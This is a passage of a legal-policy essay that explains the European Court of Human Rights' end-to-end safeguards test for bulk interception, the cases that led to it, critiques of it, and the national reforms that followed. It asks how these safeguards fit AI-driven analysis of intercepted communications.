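# End-to-end safeguards for bulk interception as a model for overseeing AI in state surveillance

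## Bulk interception and the law before 2021

In bulk interception, a state collects all the traffic on chosen communication routes and searches it afterwards, without first naming a suspect. Targeted interception, the ordinary wiretap, starts from a person or an address. The United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden all intercept in bulk, mostly to follow events abroad and to find threats that nobody has yet reported. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may do this only with "end-to-end safeguards": a check of necessity and proportionality at each stage, independent approval at the start, supervision, and independent review afterwards.

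The judges had in mind a process in which machines filter and human analysts read. AI systems can now do much of the reading too, and it is unclear how well safeguards designed for that process work when software chooses, reads, ranks or summarises the material. Judging this requires an understanding of how interception works and what law the Court had inherited by 2021.

### From a cable to an intelligence report

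One of the most detailed public accounts of bulk interception comes from the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), whose members have access to highly classified material. It describes the work of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Committee blacked out most of the numbers before publication, so the report outlines this work without showing its scale.

When someone in Manchester emails a friend in Karachi, the network splits the message into packets, small units of data that travel by whatever combination of routes is quickest and cheapest. The packets may travel separately and pass through several countries. They travel mostly through fibre-optic cables. Each cable carries several bearers, separate routes that GCHQ likened to television channels. One transatlantic cable had eight fibres carrying 47 bearers. Bearers that share a fibre usually use different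 frequencies of light. In 2015, about 100,000 bearers connected the global internet.

Whether GCHQ copies the email depends first on which bearers it taps. It could reach only a small percentage of them, and had the resources to process only a fraction of those. It chose among them by running surveys lasting a few seconds or minutes and judging the likely intelligence value of the traffic. GCHQ gets only the packets that cross a tapped bearer, so it may get all of the email, part of it or none.

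Either of two systems may process the email on a tapped bearer. One compares passing traffic with a list of "simple selectors", search terms such as an email address that relate to a known target. It keeps the email if the friend in Karachi is on the list and discards it if not. The other system runs on fewer bearers and can pick up people nobody has yet identified. It first applies broad rules that discard most of the traffic, then runs complex queries on the rest. Each query combines perhaps three or four criteria, which makes false positives, irrelevant items that the search wrongly picks out, much less likely. Matching items go into an index, which analysts use much like a page of web search results, and they can open only the items listed there.

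An analyst then decided which of the selected messages to read. According to the UK Government's submissions in *Big Brother Watch*, the analyst first had to record why seeing the material was necessary and proportionate, and GCHQ's systems blocked access until that record existed. Even among messages that matched a known target's selector, analysts left the vast majority unopened because the agencies did not have the resources to examine them all. Material that an analyst read could be used in an intelligence report, which other agencies in the UK or abroad could receive. By default, GCHQ deleted the selected messages within a few months and kept the report.

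The choice of bearers, selectors and queries determines what analysts can read, and in 2015 hardly anyone outside GCHQ could see how it made that choice. The Intelligence and Security Committee found, for example, that neither ministers nor the oversight commissioners knew that the number of selection rules had doubled between March and November 2014.

### Content and related communications data

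The text of the email is its content. The related communications data are the two email addresses, the time, and the internet addresses of the computers. For a mobile call, these data include the phone's rough location, and for web browsing, the domains someone visited.

GCHQ handled the two differently. It kept content only when a search picked it out, but it extracted the related data from every bearer it tapped, and it could hold them for several months even if no query had selected them. The Government's reason was that finding an unknown threat can mean piecing together scraps that at first looked like nothing. The email to Karachi might therefore disappear within days while the record of its sending stayed. The Committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ got its main value from the information around messages and not from reading them. (Some of that information came out of the messages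 themselves, and British law still counted it as content.)

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights was "not persuaded" that acquiring related data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than acquiring content. Governments have tended to regard it as less intrusive. The United Kingdom had argued to the Court that examining the most private messages is always worse than examining data about them, even data that an agency has combined into a detailed picture. That is hard to dispute for a single message, but an agency that collects in bulk acquires data about many. The Court reasoned that each message comes with several pieces of data, which may stay readable when the content is encrypted. Combined over months, these data show whom a person knows, where that person goes and what he or she looks up. The Court did not find the two equally intrusive, but its doubt was enough for it to test both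 against the same safeguards.

The intimate picture appears only once something assembles it, and at this scale only software can.

### Three kinds of automated analysis

The oldest kind matches fixed terms. A person writes a rule, such as a single address or a combination of four criteria, and the software returns whatever satisfies it. Someone else can read the rule and see why an email matched. The selector lists and complex queries in the Committee's account seem to be of this kind, as do the "catchwords" that Germany's foreign intelligence service used.

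Engineers train a model on examples of messages that turned out to matter and messages that did not, and the software adjusts itself until it can tell them apart. It then gives each new email a score or a category, and people must decide how high a score justifies an analyst's time. Nobody writes the rule the model uses, and usually nobody can work it out by inspecting the finished model. It is hard to tell how much GCHQ relied on such models in 2015. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the agency could find patterns in communications data associated with activities such as attack planning, but a redaction follows, and outsiders cannot know whether people wrote those patterns or software learned them. Access Now, a digital rights group that intervened in *Big Brother Watch*, argued that machine learning had already made large data sets more invasive because algorithms could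 draw inferences from them.

Large language models are also trained models, but they learn from enormous quantities of text and can do work that used to need a human reader. Such a model can translate the email, summarise it, or assess whether the two friends are planning something harmful. Set up as an AI agent, it can also choose its own searches, open the results and decide where to look next. In GCHQ's process, searching ended and examination began when a person opened an item. An agent can do both without a person opening anything.

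Language models also loosen a practical limit on how much intercepted material gets read. Analysts left most matching items unread because there were too many. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, describes AI as a solution to the intelligence agencies' data bottleneck that lets them analyse material faster and in new ways. With enough computing power, an agency could have software read every matching item, though it is disputed whether reading by a machine legally counts as an intrusion.

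### Two courts and the Article 8 test

People often confuse the two European courts that rule on surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. The EU Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, applies EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Norwegian Government urged the Strasbourg judges not to adopt the Luxembourg court's concepts. It pointed out that nineteen Convention states were outside the EU at the relevant time, that the Charter contains a separate right to data protection, and that the Luxembourg court uses a test of "strict necessity" which the Strasbourg court does not. The article numbers add to the confusion, because the Charter's data protection right is its Article 8, while Article 8 of the Convention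 protects private life and correspondence. The Strasbourg court decides bulk interception cases mainly under the Convention's Article 8.

A complainant must first show an interference with the right, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights followed its earlier cases and held that the mere existence of a law permitting secret monitoring threatens everyone to whom the state might apply it, and that this threat is itself an interference. The government must then justify the interference on three counts.

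The interference must be "in accordance with the law". It needs a basis in national law, and people must be able to find that law and foresee its consequences. It must also pursue a legitimate aim listed in Article 8, such as national security or the prevention of crime. The Court dealt with this requirement in one short paragraph in *Weber*. Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society", which mostly means that the intrusion must be proportionate to the aim.

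The Court gives national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, to judge whether surveillance is necessary. The margin is wide for national security, but it has a limit because secret surveillance may, in the words of *Weber*, "undermine or even destroy democracy under the cloak of defending it". The Court therefore requires adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. In practice, this has shifted the argument from whether a state may use interception at all to how it controls the people who carry it out.

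Foreseeability has a special meaning for wiretapping laws. People should normally be able to work out from the law what will follow from a given act, but a suspect who could predict a wiretap would stop using the phone. The law must instead make clear to citizens in which circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may intercept, and it must define how much discretion officials have. The Court requires this because power exercised in secret is prone to arbitrary use and because the technology keeps growing more sophisticated. In later surveillance cases it has examined lawfulness and necessity together, because clear rules against abuse are evidence for both.

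### From telephone taps to bulk regimes

In telephone-tapping cases such as *Huvig v. France* (1990), the Court developed six minimum safeguards that national law must set out:

1. the nature of the offences that can justify an interception order;
2. the categories of people whose telephones the state may tap;
3. a limit on how long the tapping may last;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
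5. the precautions for passing the data to others;
6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase the recordings.

The list assumes a crime and a suspect, but *Weber and Saravia* applied it to a German law that let the Federal Intelligence Service monitor international calls carried by satellite or radio link and pick out those containing catchwords. Two people living in Uruguay had complained about the law. Parliament had first permitted this monitoring only to detect an armed attack on Germany, and in 1994 it added dangers such as terrorism, arms trafficking and counterfeiting.

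The Court found all six safeguards in the German law. The statute listed the offences. Orders lasted three months at most, with renewals, and officials had to check every six months whether they still needed the stored data. The second safeguard requires the law to define who can be monitored, and the Court had to interpret it broadly. The law covered people who used a catchword in an international call over the relevant links, and foreigners whose lines the service could monitor deliberately. The first group is an unusual category because callers enter it by saying a word on a list they have never seen. The Court also gave weight to Germany's institutions, above all the independent G 10 Commission, which had to authorise the monitoring and had substantial power over every stage of it. The Court declared the complaint inadmissible.

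Two years later, the United Kingdom lost *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which three civil liberties organisations alleged that during the 1990s a Ministry of Defence facility at Capenhurst, in Cheshire, could intercept 10,000 telephone channels at once on the link from Dublin to London and the continent. The Court saw no reason to apply different standards of clarity to general surveillance programmes and individual taps. Under the British statute of 1985, a warrant could cover any kind of communication between the United Kingdom and abroad, and the Court called the resulting discretion "virtually unfettered". The rules for selecting, sharing and destroying the material were in internal manuals that the public could not see. The Government argued that publishing them might damage intelligence gathering, but the Court pointed out that Germany had put comparable rules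 into its statute, including a requirement that each monitoring order list its search terms. British law failed because it was not clear enough, so the Court did not consider whether the interception was necessary.

Together, the two decisions favoured states that published their interception rules. They dealt less with whether rules designed for tapping a single telephone line were suitable for bulk interception from a cable.

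### The Snowden disclosures

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They indicated that GCHQ, under the codename TEMPORA, was tapping bearers and storing huge volumes of the data they carried. They also described two American programmes, PRISM, which obtained the communications of specific targets from internet companies, and Upstream, which collected from cables. The NSA later acknowledged both. US law also permits collection with no target. Just Security, a site on national security law, recounts that under one such programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

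The leaks gave campaigners specific practices to challenge in court. Big Brother Watch and others applied to the European Court of Human Rights in September 2013. Ten human rights organisations went first to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence services. The Government would neither confirm nor deny that TEMPORA existed, so the Tribunal ruled on assumed facts, after five days of public hearings and a closed session that the claimants could not attend. It thought that listing selectors in a warrant would be "entirely unrealistic". The organisations then applied to the European Court too. In 2018 a seven-judge Chamber of that court found by a majority that the British regime violated the Convention, and the case went to the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber.

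In *Big Brother Watch*, the Grand Chamber conceded that *Weber* and *Liberty* had never expressly addressed the different nature and scale of bulk surveillance. Far more of life had moved online since those judgments. The first two of the six safeguards, the offences and the categories of people, did not readily fit a search that begins with neither. The judges still left states free to decide whether to intercept in bulk, but they replaced the six safeguards with eight criteria and a four-stage process for judging how states do it.

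## The end-to-end safeguards test of 2021

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights set out its new test in paragraphs 322 to 364 of *Big Brother Watch*, before it examined British law. On the same day, 25 May 2021, it applied the test in almost the same words to Swedish signals intelligence in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*. The test therefore covers any Convention state that intercepts in bulk.

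The judges knew little about how bulk interception systems work. The United Kingdom had not told them how many bearers GCHQ tapped, how many selectors it used or how precise those selectors were. The Court accepted that states have a legitimate need for secrecy here, and concluded that it had to judge bulk interception by the safeguards around it. This helps explain why the test focuses on who approves interception, who checks it and what the law allows, since judges can assess these without seeing what a system does.

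### Why the wiretapping rules did not fit

The Court gave three reasons for treating bulk interception differently from an ordinary wiretap. First, bulk interception mostly concerns communications that cross borders, often those of people abroad whom the state could not monitor in any other way. Second, police tap telephones to investigate crimes, while states appear to use bulk interception for foreign intelligence, counter-terrorism, counter-espionage and the early detection of cyberattacks. Third, even when an agency uses bulk interception against a known person, it searches the traffic on its tapped bearers for a strong selector, such as an email address, rather than monitoring the person's devices.

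For these reasons the Court dropped the list of offences and the categories of people from the six wiretapping safeguards. It also set aside "reasonable suspicion", the requirement in criminal investigations that the authorities have grounds to suspect a particular person. The Court called this "less germane" because bulk interception is in principle preventive and may begin without a suspect. National law must instead state clearly the grounds on which the authorities may order bulk interception and the circumstances in which they might intercept someone's communications. The other four safeguards, on duration, handling, sharing and erasure, still apply.

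In *UK mass interception laws violates human rights and fight continues*, Privacy International, one of the applicants, counted several gains in the judgment but regretted the loss of individual suspicion. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque of the European Court of Human Rights went much further in a separate opinion. He agreed that the British regime violated Article 8 but thought all three of the majority's reasons were factually unsound.

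On the foreign focus, he pointed to the British Government's own submissions that analysts might run many thousands of queries a week on the related communications data of people known or believed to be in the United Kingdom. On the different purposes, he complained that the majority had relied on what states "appear to" do and had no evidence of what they did. He also thought a strong selector could be more intrusive than a wiretap, because it can pick up messages that merely mention the target. On suspicion, he found the Government's argument circular: bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion.

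The circularity charge is less convincing when an agency uses bulk interception to search for a known person. An agency looking for people whom nobody has yet identified cannot begin by suspecting them. But once an analyst uses a known person's email address as a selector, the agency has a target and could say why it suspects that person. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak took roughly this position in a joint opinion, which called for a standard similar to reasonable suspicion, above all once an agency singles out an identified individual. The majority required only that the agency record a justification for each such selector and have it approved internally.

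The emphasis on foreign communications may also leave people abroad less protected. Watt (Strasbourg Observers, 2021) argued that the ruling adds to a split between legal standards for domestic and foreign surveillance.

### Four stages of growing intrusion

The Court described bulk interception as "a gradual process" and divided it into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and related communications data and keeps them for an initial period. It may filter out traffic that is unlikely to be useful.
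2. It applies selectors to what it has kept. This searching is mostly automated, and it may be the point at which the agency begins to target individuals.
3. Analysts examine the selected material for the first time.
4. The agency stores the data and uses the results, for example in an intelligence report, and may share them with other agencies at home or abroad.

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the Court's premise is that the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. It does not consider copying traffic and immediately discarding part of it a "particularly significant" interference. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when information about a particular person is analysed or an analyst examines the content of messages.

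The British Government had argued that the only meaningful interference came when it selected communications for examination. The Court disagreed, citing its earlier rulings that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, and that people need stronger safeguards when their personal data are processed automatically.

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak thought that the majority still underrated the first stage. At that stage the state holds everything that crossed the chosen bearers, probably including much of what millions of people send, and none of the later stages could happen without it. People who suspect that their messages are being intercepted may also change how they behave, whether or not anyone reads them. The judges were also troubled that nobody had told the Court how agencies decide what to discard. Agencies must use some criteria, but the majority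 did not discuss them. If a trained model does this filtering, even the agency may struggle to state the criteria.

The premise that intrusion grows as interception proceeds fits the process the Court examined, in which GCHQ's systems reduced the material at each step and a person looked only at what was left. It fits less well if software analyses most of the traffic early on, because a detailed picture of someone could then exist before any analyst opens a message.

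The Court accepted that regimes may not all follow the same model and that the stages "will not necessarily be discrete or followed in strict chronological order". An AI agent that moves back and forth between the second stage and something very like the third would therefore not escape the test by blurring the stages alone. The Court did not explain which safeguards apply when two stages run together. Since it tied the need for safeguards to the degree of intrusion, the natural reading is that the stricter set applies, but the judgment does not settle the point.

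### The fundamental safeguards and the eight criteria

In paragraph 350 the Court set out the end-to-end safeguards, which it regards as "fundamental" and as the "cornerstone" of any regime that complies with Article 8. They are an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, independent authorisation at the outset (when the agency defines the object and scope of the operation), supervision, and independent review afterwards.

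People rarely know that an agency has intercepted their messages, so they cannot challenge it themselves, and the state often cannot tell the public how its regime operates. This secrecy makes it especially important that independent bodies examine the system on people's behalf. The authorising body need not be a court, as long as it is independent of the executive. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque would have required judges at every point, including for the choice of individual bearers and strong selectors.

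The Court then listed eight matters that national law must define clearly:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may approve bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for giving approval;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing the material to others;
6. how long interception may last, how long the agency may store the material, and when it must erase or destroy it;
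7. how an independent authority supervises compliance with these rules, and what it can do about breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has when it finds a breach.

Much of this list is older than 2021. The fourth, fifth and sixth criteria restate the four wiretapping safeguards that the Court kept, and the first two are looser substitutes for the two it dropped. The criteria on authorisation, supervision and later review are additions, but they were also familiar, since the Court had considered supervision and remedies alongside the six safeguards in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015).

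National law may treat related communications data somewhat differently from content, provided that these safeguards are in place.

The eight criteria specify what the law must define, but set few standards for how good the defined procedure must be. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak criticised the list for this reason. A statute could clearly describe a weak approval procedure. The judges accepted that the gap is partly filled by the preceding paragraphs of the judgment, where the Court set some substantive requirements. For example, the authorising body must know the purpose of the interception and the communication routes that the agency is likely to tap.

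### The global assessment

The Court examines each of the eight criteria and then makes a "global assessment" of the whole regime, so failing one criterion does not automatically put a state in breach of the Convention. The Court looks mainly at whether the law contains enough guarantees against abuse and whether end-to-end safeguards cover the process. It also considers how the regime operates in practice and whether there is evidence of actual abuse.

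In paragraph 370 of its judgment, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may keep relatively wide grounds for bulk interception if the rest of its system contains sufficient guarantees to compensate. British ministers could order bulk interception on grounds of national security, serious crime, or the country's economic well-being where this also affected national security. These grounds were fairly broad, and the Court acknowledged that broader grounds create more room for abuse. But it reasoned that narrower grounds would protect people only if other safeguards ensured that the authorities kept to them and intercepted only when necessary and proportionate. Good controls on how officials apply the grounds therefore matter as much as precise wording.

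Safeguards can only partly compensate for wide grounds for interception. Checks are necessary, since a statute that permits interception only against terrorism achieves little if nobody checks whether terrorism was the real reason. But wide grounds also weaken those checks. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak noted that British law did not appear to define "national security" anywhere. They argued that an authorising body has to compare a request with some standard, and that its approval cannot protect people effectively if that standard is vague.

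The Court's treatment of related communications data is harder to defend. Under British law, an analyst needed a minister's personal approval to search content for the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands, but not to run the same search on related communications data. The Court called the approval requirement the principal statutory safeguard on selecting material, but decided that the exception should not carry "decisive weight" in the overall assessment. It said it cared more about whether an effective mechanism controlled the choice of selectors, yet in the same judgment it found Britain's control of selectors deficient. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque complained that an overall assessment lets the Court reach whatever result it wants, and the Court's reasoning here gives his complaint some support.

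Strong safeguards can offset weak ones only up to a point. The European Court of Human Rights praised Britain's supervision as independent and effective and described the Investigatory Powers Tribunal as a robust remedy, but these strengths did not make up for the lack of independent authorisation and the weak control of selectors. All the judges agreed that the regime violated Article 8, according to the Court's press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

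It is less clear whether any single safeguard is indispensable. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak wanted minimum standards to be "thick red lines", so that missing one would always mean a violation. The Court now calls the older wiretapping safeguards "principles" that provide a "useful framework". In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), Ní Loideáin concluded that they effectively amount to "no more than best practice" within an overall assessment.

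That seems too pessimistic about the safeguards in paragraph 350, which the Court described in mandatory language and treated as decisive in the British case. But Britain's system had several serious faults, so we cannot tell from the judgment what would happen to a state that lacked independent authorisation but did everything else well. A government planning to use AI in its interception system would find it just as hard to predict whether excellent supervision could compensate for, say, a model whose selection criteria nobody can explain.

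### Does the test replace substance with procedure?

Many critics objected more to the whole approach than to particular safeguards. Marko Milanovic, a human rights law scholar, called the judgment a "permanent normalisation of mass surveillance in human rights terms". The ECHR Blog's *Guest Post on Big Brother Watch and Others v UK* (2021) quotes him and argues that the applicants won at best a Pyrrhic victory. They defeated one set of British rules, but the Court refused to treat bulk surveillance as a harm in itself. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), on the Swedish case, also finds "normalization" a more accurate description than a win for privacy.

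Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, develop the objection in detail. Human rights bodies, they argue, should test an intrusion in five steps:

1. whether it leaves the core of the right untouched;
2. whether it has a proper basis in law;
3. whether it serves a legitimate aim;
4. whether it is necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve that aim;
5. whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

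In their view, the Court now examines only the second step in bulk interception cases. It assumes that the surveillance is useful and lets governments weigh the benefit against the harm.

For evidence, they searched both 2021 judgments for the word "proportionality". They found 60 uses in the British case and 18 in the Swedish one, and report that the Court's own assessment uses the word only to describe what national authorities must do. This is slightly overstated, because at one point in the British judgment the Court itself relates proportionality to the less intrusive means a state may have for monitoring people on its own territory. But it does so only in passing, and it does not weigh what bulk interception achieves against the loss of privacy in either judgment.

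The usefulness of bulk interception remains disputed. The Court accepted that it is "of vital importance" for identifying threats. It cited the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a British official who had seen much secret material and concluded that no combination of alternatives could replace bulk interception. Duroy and Scheinin looked at six short case summaries that the Reviewer had published in 2015. They conclude that in at least four, the authorities had used bulk data to follow up an existing suspicion, not to discover an unknown threat. They also argue on statistical grounds that terrorists are so rare among the senders of everyday messages that searching the whole flow cannot be a useful way to find them.

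Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Six redacted summaries are a small sample, and following up a suspicion can itself be valuable. The Reviewer's conclusion rests on material outsiders cannot examine. The statistical argument is stronger against searching for unknown terrorists than against the other uses the Court had in mind, such as detecting cyberattacks.

In reply to the charge of proceduralism, the Court distinguishes between deciding to intercept in bulk and operating the system. National authorities have a wide margin in the decision because states face threats from international networks that use sophisticated technology to avoid detection, and some of these threats exist only online. But their margin in operating the system "must be narrower". Duroy and Scheinin stress the wide margin and pass over the narrow one. The Court also promised to consider how a regime works in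 practice, and in the British case it looked at what the supervisor's inspectors had done.

Defenders of this kind of review also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities are primarily responsible for protecting Convention rights, under the Court's supervision. On this view, judges in Strasbourg are badly placed to decide whether the benefits of a secret programme in another country justify its harms, and can do more good by insisting on a national body with the access and powers to decide. Duroy and Scheinin cite Robert Spano as one of the commentators who see the Court's approach as pragmatic restraint. Spano wrote about "process-based review" in 2018 and presided over the Grand Chamber in 2021.

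The defence answers part of the criticism, because proportionality is still part of the test. Somebody in the national system must assess it at every stage, and the British regime failed partly because nobody independent did so at the outset. But the Court checks only that the national body exists and has suitable powers, not whether its assessments are right. A state could meet all eight criteria without ever showing that its interception had found anything. Duroy and Scheinin fear that governments will treat the criteria as instructions for making intrusive programmes lawful. AI poses a similar risk, because an independent body could follow a flawless procedure in approving a new tool and still not know how often the tool is wrong.

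Judge Pinto de Albuquerque would have avoided the problem by allowing bulk interception only through strong selectors aimed at people under reasonable suspicion. He noted that 23 European states prohibit untargeted bulk interception, explicitly or implicitly, and that only seven Council of Europe states carry it out. His rule would be much easier to apply than a global assessment. It would also end the search for unknown threats, which is the main reason governments give for intercepting in bulk.

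### Later judgments

Later cases suggest that the Court can be stricter than its critics feared, though most of them concern other kinds of surveillance or states that it trusts less. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), it stressed that procedural safeguards must work in practice. Duroy and Scheinin think it unclear whether this applies to mass surveillance and to every state. There is good reason to think it does, since the global assessment of 2021 already includes the "actual operation" of a regime. The Court cited an earlier *Ekimdzhiev* judgment, from 2007, on that point.

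*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is the greater challenge to the 2021 approach. Russian law required all users' internet communications to be stored, gave the security services direct access to them, and required encrypted messages to be decrypted. Duroy and Scheinin point out that the Court could have found a violation by applying the eight criteria. It went further and held that general access to the content of communications "without sufficient safeguards" impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life. No benefit can justify an intrusion on the essence of a right, so there is no need to weigh benefits against harms. The 2021 judgments do not mention such an essence.

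The words "without sufficient safeguards" make the Strasbourg ruling narrower than it first appears, because they leave open whether a state with better procedures could lawfully have the same access. The EU Court of Justice used nearly the same wording in its first *Schrems* judgment in 2015, but without that qualification.

Duroy and Scheinin welcome *Podchasov* but worry that it will remain an isolated "good" judgment against a "bad" country. They suspect the Court trusts western European governments more than others. They also mention a possible difference between the cases: the Russian one concerned content, while the 2021 cases mainly involved metadata, their term for related communications data. This does not fit the British judgment, where most of the Court's assessment concerned content. A simpler explanation is that Russia gave its security services direct access without adequate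 safeguards, whereas Britain and Sweden had substantial supervision. That would make the two approaches compatible, but only a comparable case against a western state could show whether the Court would apply *Podchasov* there.

Duroy and Scheinin also list *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024) among recent judgments in which the Court shows signs of protecting privacy more firmly. They are unsure whether these judgments amount to a change of direction.

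The concern with guarantees against arbitrary power extends well beyond interception. *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (Vassileva, 2026) describes a judgment of 17 February 2026 on a Bulgarian law that allowed the secret services to place undercover agents inside organisations and the liberal professions. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because the law contained no effective guarantees against arbitrary action.

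## What the test changed in the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland

The United Kingdom and Sweden both lost their cases before the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights on 25 May 2021 and had to amend their laws. Switzerland was not a party to either case, but in 2025 a Swiss court applied the same test to Swiss interception and found more faults than the Grand Chamber had found in either of the other two countries.

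When a state loses a case at the European Court of Human Rights, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's members, supervises what the state does to comply. The Committee closes the case once it considers the state's measures sufficient.

### The United Kingdom

The Grand Chamber found three central faults in the British regime, which rested on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Ministers approved the warrants, and nobody independent of the executive had to agree. Warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors GCHQ meant to use. Analysts could search with a strong selector, one tied to an identifiable person, without prior approval, even from within the agency. The Court also found a violation of Article 10, on freedom of expression, because the regime did too little to protect journalists' confidential material.

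The Council of Europe's *Secret surveillance regime adjusted to Convention standards* lists the changes that led the Committee to end its supervision on 11 December 2024:

- Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior judge must approve each warrant as well as a minister (the "double lock").
- Under the same Act, an application must specify every operational purpose for which analysts may select material for examination.
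- Under amended operational procedures, an "approver" must confirm that targeting an identifiable person is necessary and proportionate, unless someone has already approved that person as a target.
- A remedial order of 2024 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval for searches aimed at confidential journalistic material or sources, and for keeping what they find.
- Regulations of 2018 added a serious crime threshold and independent authorisation for requests for communications data from telecoms companies.

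The 2021 test accounts for only part of the United Kingdom's reforms. The double lock fixed the most serious fault, but Parliament enacted it about four and a half years before the Grand Chamber ruled. The applicants brought their case in 2013, so the litigation may have added to the pressure for a new Act, which was already strong after the Snowden disclosures. The remedial order is the clearest result of the judgment, because the Government made it to bring the 2016 Act into line with the ruling.

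It is also doubtful whether the reforms fully repair the fault concerning categories of selectors. A judge can learn from an operational purpose why analysts want to look at material, but needs the categories of selectors to know how they will find it, for instance with a list of telephone numbers or with queries that pick out patterns of behaviour. Two warrants with the same purpose could therefore expose very different numbers of people. The Council of Europe credits the United Kingdom with the duty to specify purposes but names no separate duty to specify categories.

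### Sweden

Sweden started from a stronger position. Its signals intelligence agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), already needed a permit from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Court. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, whose board is chaired by current or former permanent judges, supervised the agency from beginning to end and could examine its search terms. A seven-judge Chamber had found no violation in 2018.

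The Grand Chamber disagreed by 15 votes to 2. The European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), explains that the main features of the Swedish regime met the Convention's requirements but that the regime had three defects.

No clear rule obliged the FRA to destroy intercepted material that contained no personal data. This gap mattered because Article 8 protects correspondence as well as private life, and the messages of a company or foundation may contain no personal data. The applicant, Centrum för rättvisa, was a foundation that represents people in lawsuits against the state.

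Nor did Swedish legislation require the FRA to consider individuals' privacy when it decided whether to send intelligence to foreign partners.

The third defect was the lack of effective review afterwards. The Inspectorate gave the FRA access to the communications that a permit covered, and it handled requests from people who suspected that the agency had intercepted their messages. It could end up reviewing operations in which it had taken part. The Court objected to this dual role and to the lack of reasoned decisions for members of the public.

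Sweden changed its legislation in 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case concerning shortcomings* (2025), the reform introduced a clear rule on destroying non-personal material, a duty to consider privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and an effective system of independent later review. The Committee ended its supervision at its meeting of 10–12 June 2025, expressing "confidence and expectation" that Sweden would apply the new rules in line with the Convention. This was not a finding that Sweden does so in practice.

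The test itself made a difference here. A regime that had passed in 2018 failed three years later, and the legislature then addressed each defect. The judgment also helps show how far one safeguard can offset another. A permit court and a supervisor with wide access could not make up for the lack of later review and the two narrower gaps.

### Switzerland: a national court applies the test

In August 2017 Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights association, and seven individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the Federal Intelligence Service to stop intercepting cable and radio communications. The service declined to consider the request, saying that interception affected them no more than anyone else. A lower court agreed in 2019, but the Federal Supreme Court overruled it in December 2020. It held that because the claimants could not contest particular measures that the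 state kept secret, they were entitled to have the whole "system" examined, including internal directives and what officials did in practice.

That task fell to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), which ruled on 19 November 2025. Its judgment, *A-6444/2020* (2025), records an unusually thorough inquiry. The court sent questionnaires to the intelligence service, the army unit that carries out the interception, the data protection commissioner and the oversight bodies. The intelligence service alone handed over 22 confidential or secret documents. The Swiss judges knew far more about their country's system than the judges in Strasbourg had known about the British one.

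A specialist section of the same Swiss court approves cable interception, so the judges conducting the inquiry were in the awkward position of assessing their colleagues' work as well as everyone else's.

The Swiss intelligence service described the process to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht in 2021. Selected telecoms providers copy their cross-border traffic to the army's Cyber and Electromagnetic Actions service (CEA). Software reassembles the packets into emails, voice messages, documents and images, then searches these for selectors by plain text matching. Selectors are specific, such as a suspect's name or telephone number, or the order number of a product with both civilian and military uses. A general word like "bomb" would not normally qualify. Well under 0.1% of the collected data goes any further. A CEA analyst checks that data for relevance by hand, anonymises people and organisations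 in Switzerland, and passes what remains to the intelligence service.

Swiss law forbids the use of messages whose sender and recipient are both in Switzerland. The claimants argued that the CEA could not reliably recognise these messages, because an internet address may show where a mail server is but not where the recipient is. The Federal Administrative Court accepted that separating domestic traffic is not always technically possible. It did not consider this decisive, because the law bans the use of such messages and the CEA, not the intelligence service, collects the data.

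### The faults in Swiss law and practice

Swiss law satisfied the first two of the eight criteria, which cover the grounds for interception and the circumstances in which it may affect someone, but the Bundesverwaltungsgericht found faults under the other six.

The judges approved of most of the procedure for authorising cable interception. A court order lasts up to six months, and the judges deciding on a three-month renewal consider what the operation has produced. But no rule required anyone to approve strong selectors. The law bars the service from using the details of Swiss people and organisations as selectors, but it let the service search for a foreign journalist or lawyer. Radio interception needed no independent approval and had no time limit, which the judges called a fundamental fault.

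The longest list of faults concerned how officials handle the material:

- If the data point to a concrete threat to internal security, officials can restore the names of people in Switzerland without independent approval. They can also pass findings to prosecutors without it. The judges saw a danger that foreign interception would become a tool for domestic surveillance.
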